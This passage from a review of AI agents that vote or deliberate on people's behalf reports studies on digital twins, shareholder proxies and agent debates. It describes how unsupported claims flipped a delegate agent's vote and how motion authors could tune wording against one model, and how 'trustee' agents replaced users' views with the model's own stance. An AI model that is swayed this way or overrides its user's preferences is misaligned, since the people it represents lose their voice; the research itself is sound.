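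None of the profiles improved predictions in the games. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice worked about as well as using a two-hour interview and a survey. The newer model, Opus 5.5, did no better than GPT-4o. When both used interviews, their average errors were 0.285 and 0.284. Opus 5.5 did predict personality better, with the error for openness falling from 0.62 to 0.51 on a five-point scale. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how they act on those values when money is at stake. A vote on a $4,000 heat pump depends on both people's values and how they act on them when spending money.

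The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' profiles and answers to the same test questions. It matched 75.2% of answers, the best result in the study. An agent could not use this method on a new motion, because nobody would have voted on it yet.

Three of the paper's authors founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, after they collected the data but before they revised the paper.

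### How twins do on unfamiliar questions

Peng and colleagues set a harder test than Park and colleagues, who tested twins partly on subjects that the profiles also covered. Between April and June 2025 they invited people from Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to willingness to share a particular article. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with one person's full record, about 128,000 characters long, and it answered the same questions as that person. The researchers *pre-registered* the outcomes and the main measures of performance, meaning they published them before collecting the data.

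| Contents of the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's full record | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| Demographic details only | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |

The accuracy column gives partial credit for near misses. The correlation column shows how closely the twins' answers to a typical question track which people answered higher and which answered lower. A value of 1 would mean that the twins reproduced the differences between people perfectly, apart from any overall shift or stretch, and 0 would mean that their answers gave no information about those differences. A correlation of 0.20 is about as strong as the link between people's height and their intelligence.

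Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because predicting the most common answer is right for many people. Suppose 90 of the 120 owners in Ruth's building favour a new roof and 30 oppose it. Twins that say yes for everyone are right for 75% of owners, but they miss every opponent. Since they don't distinguish between owners, researchers give them a correlation of zero. Another set of twins correctly identifies 18 of the 30 opponents but wrongly lists 18 supporters as opposed. It is also right for 75% of owners, yet its correlation with their real views is 0.38. The motion passes with either set, but the first would leave the 30 opponents out of the minutes by recording a vote of 120 to 0.

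Correlation can also improve with hardly any gain in accuracy. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographic details answer 3 for both, while twins with full records might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are one point off, but only the twins with full records put the two people in the right order. This helps show which owners are keener on a heat pump, but it is less useful for voting, because an agent that overestimates its principal's support by one point can turn a reluctant no into a yes.

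*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reported similar results with other models. Zhang and Ma built twins from Twin-2K-500 on six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Google's Gemma 4, and tested them on 17 tasks from the original dataset. Average accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were within the range produced by random answers.

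Peng and colleagues also calculated a correlation across all of one person's answers, rather than across people, and found it was medium to large. This correlation can be high even when a twin has no information about the person, because people's answers tend to follow similar patterns. For example, nearly everyone rates theft as worse than jaywalking. Peng and colleagues say this is also why the original version of Park and colleagues' paper reported a much higher correlation than theirs. An owners' association votes on one motion at a time, so it needs agents that can tell the owners apart on that motion.

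The weak result in the mega-study comes partly from the profiles rather than the language model. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same profiles plus up to 650 participants' real answers to each new question, and its correlation was still below 0.29. Most of the 500 original questions measured personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences, which apparently reveal little about someone's view of hiring algorithms. Changing the language model didn't help much. The team tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.23.

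The relevance of the information about a person seems to matter more than the amount. When Zhang and Ma predicted people's personality answers, a profile with only the most relevant information did nearly as well as the complete one. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would not be worth doing to predict someone's exercise habits. Ruth's agent has a year of notes on groceries and night shifts, but when it predicts her opinion of a heat pump, it is in much the same position as the twins in the mega-study. Asking her about the pump for ten minutes would probably help it more than another year of notes on her shopping.

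### Five patterns in the errors

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the twins' errors. This analysis was exploratory, since they had not pre-registered any hypotheses about them. They describe five distortions: twins differ too little from one another, rely on stereotypes, are more accurate for some groups than for others, share certain ideological leanings, and are more rational than people.

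On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the humans' did. The answers of a twin with a full record were also closer to those of a model with no information about anyone (an average distance of 17.5% of the scale) than to those of the person it was meant to copy (25.2%). The default stance still strongly influenced agents with 128,000 characters of notes.

More detailed information about a person can make a twin answer less like a generic model and more like that person. Park and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their own survey questions. Twins given only demographic details agreed with a generic model 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Twins given both the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic model 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

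Stereotyping is a related problem. In the mega-study, the answers of twins with full records were closest to those of twins with only demographic details (13.2% of the scale apart). An agent with a long file on Ruth might therefore still answer much as it would for any nurse of her age. Park and colleagues again got a better result with more relevant profiles. Their fullest twins agreed with the person more often than with the demographic prediction, by 3.6 percentage points. Twins with the short self-description agreed more often with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 points.

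The twins' ideological leanings in the mega-study did not follow party lines. Compared with their human counterparts, twins were more accepting of hiring algorithms and found targeted advertising less intrusive. They also more often said that people can be trusted, and were more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They gave lower creativity ratings to ideas with a human source. Park and colleagues checked for a liberal or conservative lean and found almost none, but a test of that kind would not detect a lean towards technology. If the owners in a building voted on whether to let software control the heating, agents with this lean would err in the same direction for every owner.

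Twins were also too well informed, and tended to give perfect answers to factual questions that participants often got wrong. Zhang and Ma report an example from a test of *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. When asked how many African countries there are, twins on three of the models gave the correct figure, 54, in 93% to almost 100% of cases, whatever number they had seen first. In another task, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, but on five of the models only between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused it.

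Refusing the vaccine may be a mistake. A trustee could reasonably correct it, but a delegate should reproduce it. This distortion has also been the hardest to reduce. Richer profiles reduced seven of the eight statistical distortions that Park and colleagues measured, by about half in the median case, but left the excess rationality in the economic games unchanged.

Some twins reproduce human biases, but they may sometimes be repeating results from their training data. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 experimental effects that Zhang and Ma tested, while the other models reproduced between five and seven. Peng and colleagues found that their twins strongly preferred default options in a famous published experiment but not in a new experiment on the same bias. The model had probably learned the published result during training. Tests that reuse well-known questions can therefore overstate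 how closely twins resemble people.

Zhang and Ma also examined whether twins take the date into account. They used survey data from successive stages of the COVID-19 pandemic and added the date or news of recent events to the prompt. The models usually recognised this information, but it hardly improved their predictions. DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy stayed between 76.5% and 77.0% across all versions of the prompt. An agent with last year's notes on Ruth may need more than today's date to work out what she thinks now.

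### Whose answers models predict worse

The remaining distortion is that twins in the mega-study were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views or moderate religious attendance.

Richer profiles narrowed some of these differences in Park and colleagues' data. When agents had only demographic details, their accuracy differed by 7.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted political groups, and by 6.9 points between education levels. With interview and survey answers, the differences fell to 5.2 and 2.7 points. Participants' consistency also differed by 5.2 points between political groups, so some groups may be harder to predict because their members give the same answers less often when asked again.

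Other gaps in accuracy did not shrink. The gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. The gap by race was 1.8 points with demographic details and 3.6 with interviews, because interviews helped some groups more than others. Accuracy was about the same for men and women throughout. The figures are least reliable for people who did not finish high school, who made up 2.3% of the sample instead of the targeted 10.6%. Every interview and survey was in English, so the results may not hold for people who would speak to their agents in another language.

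Surveys that use twins in place of respondents raise similar concerns. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that such surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the artificial respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. These results are about totals rather than individuals, but a vote is also a total, so some groups could lose votes if agents made the same errors.

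### What a matching answer leaves out

A prediction test counts an answer as correct however much or little the person cares about the issue. Questions with a scale record some strength of feeling, but twins tend to understate it. In all of Zhang and Ma's tasks, the twins' predictions were too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones. Any cautious predictor does this to some extent, because a middling guess is the safest when information is limited. In a group, though, it means that agents most understate the views of the owners who care most. Park and colleagues' fullest profiles reduced the problem, but their twins' survey answers still varied only 87% as much as people's answers did, up from 70% with demographic details.

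These tests also score each answer separately, and separate answers don't show what a person would give up to get something else. Ruth might oppose the heat pump but accept it if the association let her pay in instalments after her daughter's tuition, and no survey answer includes that condition. Twins are also likely to miss such deals because they make people's opinions fit together too neatly. In Park and colleagues' study, the average correlation between two attitudes was 0.12 among the participants, compared with 0.21 among their fullest twins and 0.36 among twins with only demographic details. Compromises often depend on unusual combinations of views. An owner who dislikes the pump but badly wants a bicycle shed could support the pump in return for the shed. Her agent won't propose this if it treats both as green causes and assumes she opposes the shed too.

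A form filled in alone at home also doesn't show how someone behaves when other people are watching. Peng and colleagues found weaker correlations on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, and some signs that the twins chose the acceptable answer more often than people did. In a meeting, the pressure comes from particular people. Ruth might tick "oppose" on a questionnaire but let the motion pass because the neighbour proposing it looks after her daughter during night shifts.

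## Tests in which agents cast votes for people

Few researchers have had agents vote on real proposals for people who had already recorded how they would vote. One such test took place in a classroom.

### Thirty students and ten proposals

*Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes a course at Stanford's business school in which thirty undergraduates trained agents to vote for them. Before the session, the students answered yes or no to ten real shareholder proposals, which are motions that investors put to a vote at a company's annual meeting. The teachers said only that they were collecting preferences, not that they would later use the answers to score the agents.

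In class, each student talked to an agent about how they make such decisions. The course software saved what the student said in a file and put the whole file into the prompt of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The agents then voted on the same ten proposals. They had no contact with one another in this first test, though the class later let them trade votes in a simulated legislature.

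On average, the agents matched 62% of their students' votes. Random guessing would match 50%, and chance alone would rarely produce a margin that wide over 300 votes. But random guessing is a weak baseline, since choosing the popular side on each proposal could also beat it. The students also voted only once, so the agents' match rate can't be compared with how often students would repeat their own votes.

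Two agents each matched all ten of their student's votes, after very different interviews. One student began with a paragraph about the issues she cared about most, including labor, gender and inequality, and then answered the agent's questions. After about twenty questions, she noticed that it kept returning to subjects her paragraph had already covered. She told it to ask ten quick questions that she was likely to find hard and controversial, and it moved on to gun control and healthcare, where it had no information about her views. The other student answered only a handful of questions and told his agent to argue with his answers. The agent occasionally summarised its understanding of his views, and he responded to the summaries.

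Other students were just as inventive but didn't get perfect scores. One gave five long answers that each included a rule for when it applied. For example, he said his reasoning about emissions also applied to pollution and deforestation, but not to proposals on environmental and social reporting. Another stopped after ten questions and asked the agent what it had assumed about him. The agent replied that he wanted transparency rather than restrictions. He had never said this but thought it was exactly right. A third had Claude read the newsletters she subscribes to and write a statement of her values from them.

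Hall and colleagues think that concentrating on the hardest questions and debating the answers is probably a good way to train an agent. This is plausible because an agent learns little from a question whose answer it could already guess. Some of the class's agents had evidently learned something, since if all thirty had tossed coins, the chance of two or more perfect scores would be about 1 in 2,450 (the article gives roughly 1 in 4,600). But the class's results don't establish that the interview style helped.

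Some people are easier to predict than others whatever they say in an interview, for instance because they share the model's default stance. Suppose half of the agents were right 75% of the time for this reason and the other half 49%, which gives the class average of 62%. About one class in five would then produce two or more perfect scores even if interview style made no difference. Also, only one person used each of the two successful styles, and the teachers singled out those styles after seeing the scores. A convincing test would assign styles at random to several hundred people and score the agents on proposals that did not come up in the interviews.

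### A design for shareholder votes

Company votes are convenient for testing agents because there are thousands of them, most have a yes-or-no answer, and small investors rarely take part. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents for people who own shares through mutual funds, where the fund's manager normally votes for everyone. Some large managers now let investors choose from a list of ready-made voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors did so in a pilot by the fund company Vanguard. The paper sets out a research agenda but reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how accurate such agents would be.

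In the proposed system, investors describe their background and their views on themes that are likely to come up, and revise them over time. For each proposal $p$, a language model uses what it knows about investor $i$, written $x_i$, to estimate the probability $\pi_i(x_i, p)$ that this investor would support it. The fund then adds up the probabilities, weighted by how much money $s_i$ each person has invested:

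$$\text{support} = \sum_i v_i\,\pi_i(x_i, p), \qquad v_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

The fund can cast all its votes with the majority or split them in proportion. Investors receive a notice of each vote with the agent's reasons, and can correct the agent for next time. Fulay and colleagues suggest checking the agents' accuracy by comparing their predictions with votes collected from investors on existing proposals. The Stanford class did this on a small scale.

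They leave open whether the fund should round each probability to a yes or a no before adding them up, and that choice can decide the result. In a fund with 100 investors who hold equal stakes, for example, the agents might estimate that 60 investors are each 55% likely to support a proposal and the other 40 are each 10% likely to. With rounding, the proposal gets 60 votes and passes. Without it, expected support is 37 (33 from the larger group and 4 from the smaller one), and the proposal fails. If the probabilities are accurate, 37 is the better estimate of how many investors would say yes, because rounding counts a 55% chance of support as a full vote. An agent that casts a separate ballot for each user has to round, unless it can abstain.

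### When the user has no view to copy

A probability near 50% can mean that the agent knows too little about its user or that the user hasn't made up their mind. The Stanford students were unsure what they thought on many issues. Sometimes the agent put into words a principle that the student recognised. At other times, Hall and colleagues write, it felt more as if the students were letting Claude think for them.

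A yes-or-no survey doesn't record this kind of uncertainty. If a student guesses on three of the ten proposals, even an agent that predicts her other seven answers perfectly will match only 8.5 of the ten on average, and the other 1.5 will look like the agent's mistakes.

When Ruth has no opinion on a motion, her agent could ask her, abstain or vote anyway. Asking is the most respectful option, but it takes up her time and can influence her answer. Abstaining keeps an invented opinion out of the count but leaves the decision to neighbours with firmer views. If the agent votes as her delegate, it has to guess because she has no view to follow. If it votes as her trustee, it could consider her interests, which she has even if she hasn't thought about the motion.

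The best-known argument for trustees comes from the British politician Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them judgment as well as hard work, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". Against this, *From Delegates to Trustees* cites James Madison's warning that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". Burke was also one of several hundred members of Parliament, who judged separately and often disagreed. If a million people appoint trustees that run on the same model, that model's judgment could replace the separate judgments of all those people.

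*From Delegates to Trustees* tests how a model's votes change when its role changes. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 invented American voters. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on behalf of each voter on ten contested issues, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and on five where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and fluoride in drinking water.

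As a delegate, the model simply predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it gave scores from 0 to 100 for how well off the person would be if the proposal passed and if it failed, in each of six five-year periods. The researchers combined the scores for each outcome with a standard formula from economics:

$$U(\alpha) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^{t} u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the score for period $t$, and $\alpha$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the future counts. At $\alpha = 1$, all six periods count equally. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the last period counts 1/32 as much as the first. The trustee votes yes if the total for passing is higher than the total for failing.

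In a simpler version, the model gives just one short-term and one long-term score for each outcome. One of the invented voters, Maria, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare because of her politics. As her trustee, it gave passing the proposal 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and failing 75 and 50. If the long term has weight $w$ and the short term $1 - w$, the totals are

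$$U_{\text{yes}} = 55 + 15w, \qquad U_{\text{no}} = 75 - 25w$$

The two are equal at $w = 0.5$. If the long term gets any more weight than that, the trustee votes for a policy that the delegate expects Maria to oppose. Her vote therefore depends on four scores that a model made up and a weight that somebody else chose.

On the contested issues, the models voted in line with their own default stances more often when they gave heavy weight to the long term. Claude Sonnet's votes agreed with its default stance for 57% of the voters when it acted as a delegate and 72% when it acted as a trustee. For GPT-4o, agreement rose from 63% to 83%. For the two smaller models, it rose by 11 and 13 percentage points.

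On issues where experts agree, trustees mostly moved towards the experts. For example, across the four models, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from about 75% of the voters to nearly all of them. The paper presents this as a trade-off in which trustees make better-informed decisions on settled questions and more biased ones on open questions. However, the models' default stances already matched the expert view on almost every settled question, so an agent that ignored the voter and always voted for its default stance would have produced both the shift towards experts and the bias. To show that trustees reason their way to better decisions, researchers would need to test them on questions where the default stance is wrong.

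Some of the shift also came from a tendency to vote for whatever was on the ballot. Each proposal had two opposite wordings. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted to raise tariffs on behalf of 97% of the voters and to keep tariffs low on behalf of all of them. GPT-4o was much more consistent, at least on immigration, voting to increase it on behalf of 98% of the voters and against limiting it on behalf of 93%. Its shift towards the default stance is therefore harder to explain as an effect of wording.

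The votes of Republican and lower-income voters changed the most. The table shows how often votes on contested issues agreed with the models' default stance, averaged over the four models.

| Invented voters | As delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

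For Republicans, at least 43% of votes changed sides. The models' default stances on these issues lean liberal, so Democrats' votes had little room to move closer to them. On the settled questions, Republicans' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. A party that used trustee agents to cast its members' internal votes could therefore adopt policies its members had never supported, while the agents argued that each vote was for the member's own good.

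The voters are invented, so nobody can check whether the delegates predicted them correctly or whether the trustees served them well. The four models also date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. But the larger model from each company shifted more on contested issues than the smaller one, so there is little reason to expect greater capability alone to remove the effect.

Trustees are easier to judge when everyone has the same interest and it can be measured. In *The AI Proxy Advisor*, Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to recommend shareholder votes that would raise a company's value, whatever the shareholders thought of the proposals. Their analysis relies partly on comparing outcomes on either side of a cutoff, such as proposals that only just passed or only just failed. Votes that agreed with the AI's recommendations led to higher stock returns and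 better long-term performance. One reason was that shareholders supported management's proposals too often. This is good evidence for a trustee whose users want only money, but weaker evidence for one whose users would accept a lower return to keep a company out of the arms trade. Ruth's neighbours also have no measure like a share price to show whether they chose the right heating.

### A delegate that changed its vote

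Fulay and colleagues describe AI representatives as "cheap, instantaneous, scalable, and incorruptible". In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Andrew Hall, the political scientist who taught the Stanford class, recounts building a personal delegate and then having reason to doubt that such agents are incorruptible.

Hall worked with Claude Opus 4.5 to write down Hall's views on how companies should be run. Hall favours transparency and distrusts concentrated power and proposals that put ideology ahead of evidence. Hall then chose a hard case, a proposal that Microsoft should report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The agent recommended voting no, as Hall would have, and for the same reasons.

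Then Hall added unsupported claims to the proposal, and the agent recommended voting yes. Hall's opinion, the profile, and what the proposal would require Microsoft to do hadn't changed. By the earlier definition, the initial error on this question was zero and the whole gap came from the agent's movement. The agent would have passed a prediction test on the original proposal, so the test would have missed this weakness, which Hall found in about ten minutes.

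This is one person's experience with one proposal, so it can't show how often agents fail this way. Hall notes that current models often recognise this kind of manipulation. Unsupported claims can also sway people, and shareholders pay attention to who backs a proposal. Hall mentions research suggesting that a recommendation from ISS, one of the two dominant firms that advise investors on votes, may move the result by 20 percentage points.

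A false claim has to persuade people one at a time, but wording that sways one agent may sway every agent that runs on the same model. The author of a motion could test different wordings on that model before submitting the motion, and Hall expects political campaigns to do this. In Ruth's building, the owner who wants the heat pump writes the text that 120 agents will read.

Hall also built an agent that follows the principles ISS uses. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS's recommendations on more than 90% of 35 real proposals. Agreement would probably be lower on new proposals, since Hall seems to have adjusted the instructions while looking at the results. Small changes in wording, such as stressing long-term value for shareholders rather than accountability to everyone the company affects, made a noticeable difference. A user who describes their values in a sentence or two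 may therefore decide some votes through wording they barely noticed.

The ISS-style agent was much harder to sway than a model without such instructions, although Hall reversed its recommendation on one controversial proposal. Detailed instructions about what matters therefore seem to offer some protection. Hall advises designers to have agents judge a proposal by what it requires and discount claims about who supports it. Products could also test a proposal in several wordings and warn the user if the agent's vote changes. Hall is not letting the delegate vote unsupervised for now.

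### Which way simulated votes lean

As in the earlier example with 1,000 voters, agents' errors affect the group's decision most when they lean one way. Researchers can check for such a lean by rerunning real votes with a simulated voter in place of each person.

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) was an early test, using GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2, which are now long out of date. In an earlier experiment, 180 university students had chosen among 24 projects on which the city of Zurich might spend 60,000 Swiss francs. The researchers gave 180 simulated voters the same list. The order of the projects and the type of ballot influenced the simulated votes, and the group outcomes were less diverse than the students' own. Telling the model about each student's stated preferences reduced some of these problems.

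An order effect is one example of a shared error. If every agent reads the same list and favours projects near the top, those projects gain votes across the whole group. Shuffling the list separately for each agent would spread the advantage over all the projects, which would improve the group's result without making any individual agent more accurate. A default stance that the agents share has no equally simple fix.

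*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024; final version 2026) is a much larger study, reporting 363 elections with more than 50,000 AI voters. These elections are reruns of four real votes, three US presidential elections and a local budget vote in Switzerland. They use survey data from those votes and vary the model, the ballot, the counting rule and the amount of information about each voter. The language models, which include GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3, are well behind today's best.

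In the US elections, the agents' votes matched people's individual choices 84.5% of the time. The table shows the leading candidate's margin, in percentage points, among the people surveyed and among simulated versions of them.

| Election | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 17.8 | 30.3 | 25.6 |
| 2016 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 8.8 |
| 2020 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 5.3 |

Both models erred in the same direction in each election, exaggerating the lead in 2012 and 2016 and understating it in 2020. The simulated and real votes still had the same winner each time, but mainly because the real margins were large enough or the error happened to favour the leader. In 2016, GPT-3.5 moved the margin by more than ten points towards the leader, which would have reversed the result if that candidate had been trailing by nine. Because the direction of the error changed between elections, subtracting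 a constant would not have corrected it. Both models come from OpenAI, and agents from different companies might err in the same direction less often.

### Voting rules that tolerate errors

The Swiss vote was much harder for the agents to reproduce. In 2023 the city of Aarau let residents decide how to spend 50,000 francs, choosing among 33 resident-proposed projects costing 500 to 25,000 francs each. Each of the 1,703 voters distributed ten points among at least three projects. Majumdar and colleagues had survey answers from 505 of these voters, which a model could use to try to reproduce their ballots.

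They compared ballots by checking whether the agent and the person preferred the same project in each pair. The match averaged only 5.7%, compared with 28% in a trial vote on five hypothetical projects. It was low partly because most people gave no points to most of the 33 projects, so an agent that picked different favourites had hardly any chance to match. Removing people's stated preferences for types of project from the prompt reduced the match most, and removing their political interests reduced it least. This fits the earlier finding that the relevance of information about a person matters more than the amount.

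The agents were also less consistent than people when the type of ballot changed, for example from choosing one project to handing out points. Their choices were consistent across ballot types about 69% to 76% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 97% for people. But some of the human consistency is automatic, because the researchers worked out people's simpler ballots for the real vote from the points they had given.

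Although the individual ballots were poor, the group results were surprisingly close to the real ones, and how close depended on the counting rule. The usual rule funds projects in order of votes until the money runs out. Aarau used a proportional rule called the *method of equal shares*, which divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, the winners from the AI ballots matched the real winners about 70% of the time on average, which was 31.6% higher than under the usual rule.

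Equal shares tolerates the agents' errors because cheap projects need so little support, not because the errors average out, as they do under the Borda count. With 1,703 voters, each person's share is about 29 francs. The 500-franc project needs only 18 supporters who still have their full shares, whereas a 24,000-franc climate event on the same list would need over 800. If a cheap project has 200 real supporters and the agents get half of them wrong, it can still win. Under the usual rule, a few mistaken points near the top of the ranking can let in one expensive project and push out several cheap ones.

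Majumdar and colleagues urge caution about this comparison, because equal shares funds more projects and a longer list of winners is easier to match. When they compared lists of the same length, the advantage shrank to 22.8%.

In another test, 80% of the voters were removed at random, and about 83% of the winners under equal shares stayed the same. If the result hardly changes when most people don't vote, a close match between human and AI results is stronger evidence about the rule than about how well the agents represent anyone. A rule that funded the cheapest projects, for example, would pick the same winners whatever the ballots, so human and AI results would match perfectly.

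A project that needs few supporters can still fail if most agents make the same error. In the Aarau data, the agents matched people less well if they supported projects for the elderly. A 3,500-franc gathering for people over 70 needs about 120 supporters. If most of its supporters' agents overlooked their support for it, the project could fail even under equal shares.

### Agents for people who don't vote

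In the tests described so far, agents replaced every voter, but a group might want them only for members who would otherwise be absent. To test this use, Majumdar and colleagues took the 252 Aarau voters who had completed all the surveys and identified those who resembled typical non-voters because they had little civic engagement, weak digital skills or low trust in institutions. They removed these people's ballots, checked how the winners changed, and then added AI ballots in their place.

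The AI ballots restored some of the winning projects that had dropped out, and they worked better when they replaced likely non-voters than when they replaced randomly chosen people. The effect was largest when agents replaced 94 of the 126 less engaged voters, where they recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement than in the random comparison. On average, however, this amounted to only fewer than two projects that had wrongly dropped out. More importantly, these "non-voters" had all voted, which is the only reason the researchers could check the agents' ballots. People who really stay away may want different things. The researchers do not recommend replacing non-voters with AI, and say that agents would be unsuitable for people who abstain on purpose.

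Absence matters even more when a group votes repeatedly under a rule meant to share out success over time. One such rule, *Perpetual Consensus*, gives each voter a weight that starts at 1 and rises by 1 after each round. It then reduces the combined weight of the winning option's supporters by the total number of voters, splitting the reduction among them.

In Ruth's building, 72 owners always vote to save money and 48 always vote to invest. The savers win the first round by 72 to 48. Each saver then loses 120/72, or about 1.67, in voting weight and everyone gains 1, which leaves each saver with 0.33 and each investor with 2. In the next round the investors win by 96 to 24. After five rounds the savers have won three times and the investors twice, and everyone's weight is back at 1. But if half of the investors never turn up and the rule counts only those present, there are 72 savers and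 24 investors, and the investors get about a quarter of the decisions instead of 40%.

In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025), Shah, Abels and colleagues simulated repeated votes of this kind under several rules. When some voters were absent, the results became less proportional and influence became more unequal. Voters also went through longer *dry spells*, runs of rounds in which nothing they approve of wins. The researchers then trained an agent for each absent voter on that voter's preferences. In most cases, the agents restored fairness to a level not significantly different from that at full attendance.

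An agent's mistakes can harm its user more under such rules than in a single vote. Suppose an agent representing an absent investor wrongly votes to save money, and saving wins. The investor loses the round, but the rule counts her as a winner and gives her less weight in the next one. Occasional mistakes do little harm over a long series of votes, but an agent that misunderstands her in the same way every time will keep helping her opponents win and reducing her influence. Shah and colleagues' agents each learned from one voter's choices, so their good results may not carry over to a building where fifty agents fill the gaps in their profiles with the same default stance.

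## Experiments on how agents' positions move during discussion

In the voting tests, each agent read a proposal and voted alone. Ruth's agent will often have to join a discussion as well, in a meeting or on the owners' forum, where it reads what other owners and their agents have written, replies, and later reads its own replies. Even if it starts with the right position, it may end with a different one.

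### Drift towards the model's default stance

In an early experiment, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had a model write life stories for 40 invented Republicans and 40 invented Democrats, who then debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent in each debate was told only that it was an American, so its answers showed the model's default stance. After each round, every agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10, and these ratings were kept out of the conversation.

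The third agent kept its position while the partisans moved towards it. The default stance leaned Democratic on every topic except immigration, so the Republican agents moved far. The partisans drifted in the same direction without the third agent. Even two Republican agents debating each other became more moderate, whereas people in like-minded groups often become more extreme.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested whether the model's default stance caused the movement by changing that stance. They had a Republican persona answer 100 political questions 20 times each and trained a small open model on the 2,000 answers, which took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. The debating agents kept their original life stories, but their positions shifted in a Republican direction. A company that retrains its model could therefore shift the positions of all the agents that run on it without changing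 their profiles.

In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) ran similar debates on five other models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1. Republican agents again moved towards Democratic positions, while Democratic and neutral agents stayed roughly where they started. Announcing the closing statements caused a further shift of this kind on most topics, which is a concern for any meeting where the chair calls for final positions. Unlike Taubenfeld and colleagues, Bandaru and colleagues found that like-minded agents strengthened each other's views on some topics. The two teams used different questions, prompts and scoring methods, any of which could explain the disagreement.

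The pull toward the model's own answer also appears in newer models, though it is far from total. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 on yes-or-no questions about moral dilemmas and the news. Each agent started with an assigned side and some of the relevant facts. After three rounds of discussion, the majority's answer matched the model's own direct answer in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on who could read whose messages. If the two answers were unrelated, they would match about half the time.

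Agents also dropped facts during discussion. In GPT-4.1 groups discussing the news, 68% of the important facts the agents started with no longer appeared in anyone's contribution by the third round. When the agents wrote three rounds without any exchange, they lost only 19%. Specific details disappeared more often than general statements. Ruth's agent might open by saying that she works nights and sleeps during the day, and three rounds later the group might be writing about comfort and sustainability. Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their positions diverse but did little to preserve the facts.

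### How much of the movement comes from discussion

An agent's position can change during a discussion for reasons other than the discussion itself. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) separated these changes from those the discussion caused. They gave six models the profiles of 640 invented Korean citizens and asked them to choose between two positions on questions of environmental and family policy. Then they put the agents into groups of six, with three agents on each side. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds and could read everything the others had said. It also chose a position privately before the discussion and after each round.

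Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. On six of the seven questions that the researchers could test with evenly split rooms, a clear majority formed. Rooms usually ended with similar splits whether they started unanimously on one side, unanimously on the other or evenly divided, and sometimes the final majority held a position that none of the agents had held at the start.

Jang and colleagues then ran the same rooms as monologues, in which each agent saw only its own earlier turns. The rooms ended with nearly the same split of positions. For example, after six agents running on GPT-6-sol, the study's main model, debated whether the environment should come before economic growth, an average of 5.7 chose the environment. The average was also 5.7 when the agents wrote alone. For five of the six models, the average difference between debating and writing alone was less than half an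 agent per room.

Asking GPT-6-sol the question again, with no writing in between, changed 16% of its answers but left the rooms close to an even split. The shift to one side therefore seems to come from writing out reasons and reading them back, although the experiment can't show exactly why.

The agents did influence one another a little. In GPT-6-sol's rooms, the results of a debate and a monologue differed by about a third of an agent more than the results of two runs of the same monologue. Most of this effect came from the one question that had closely divided the personas, which was whether to solve environmental problems through stronger penalties or voluntary efforts.

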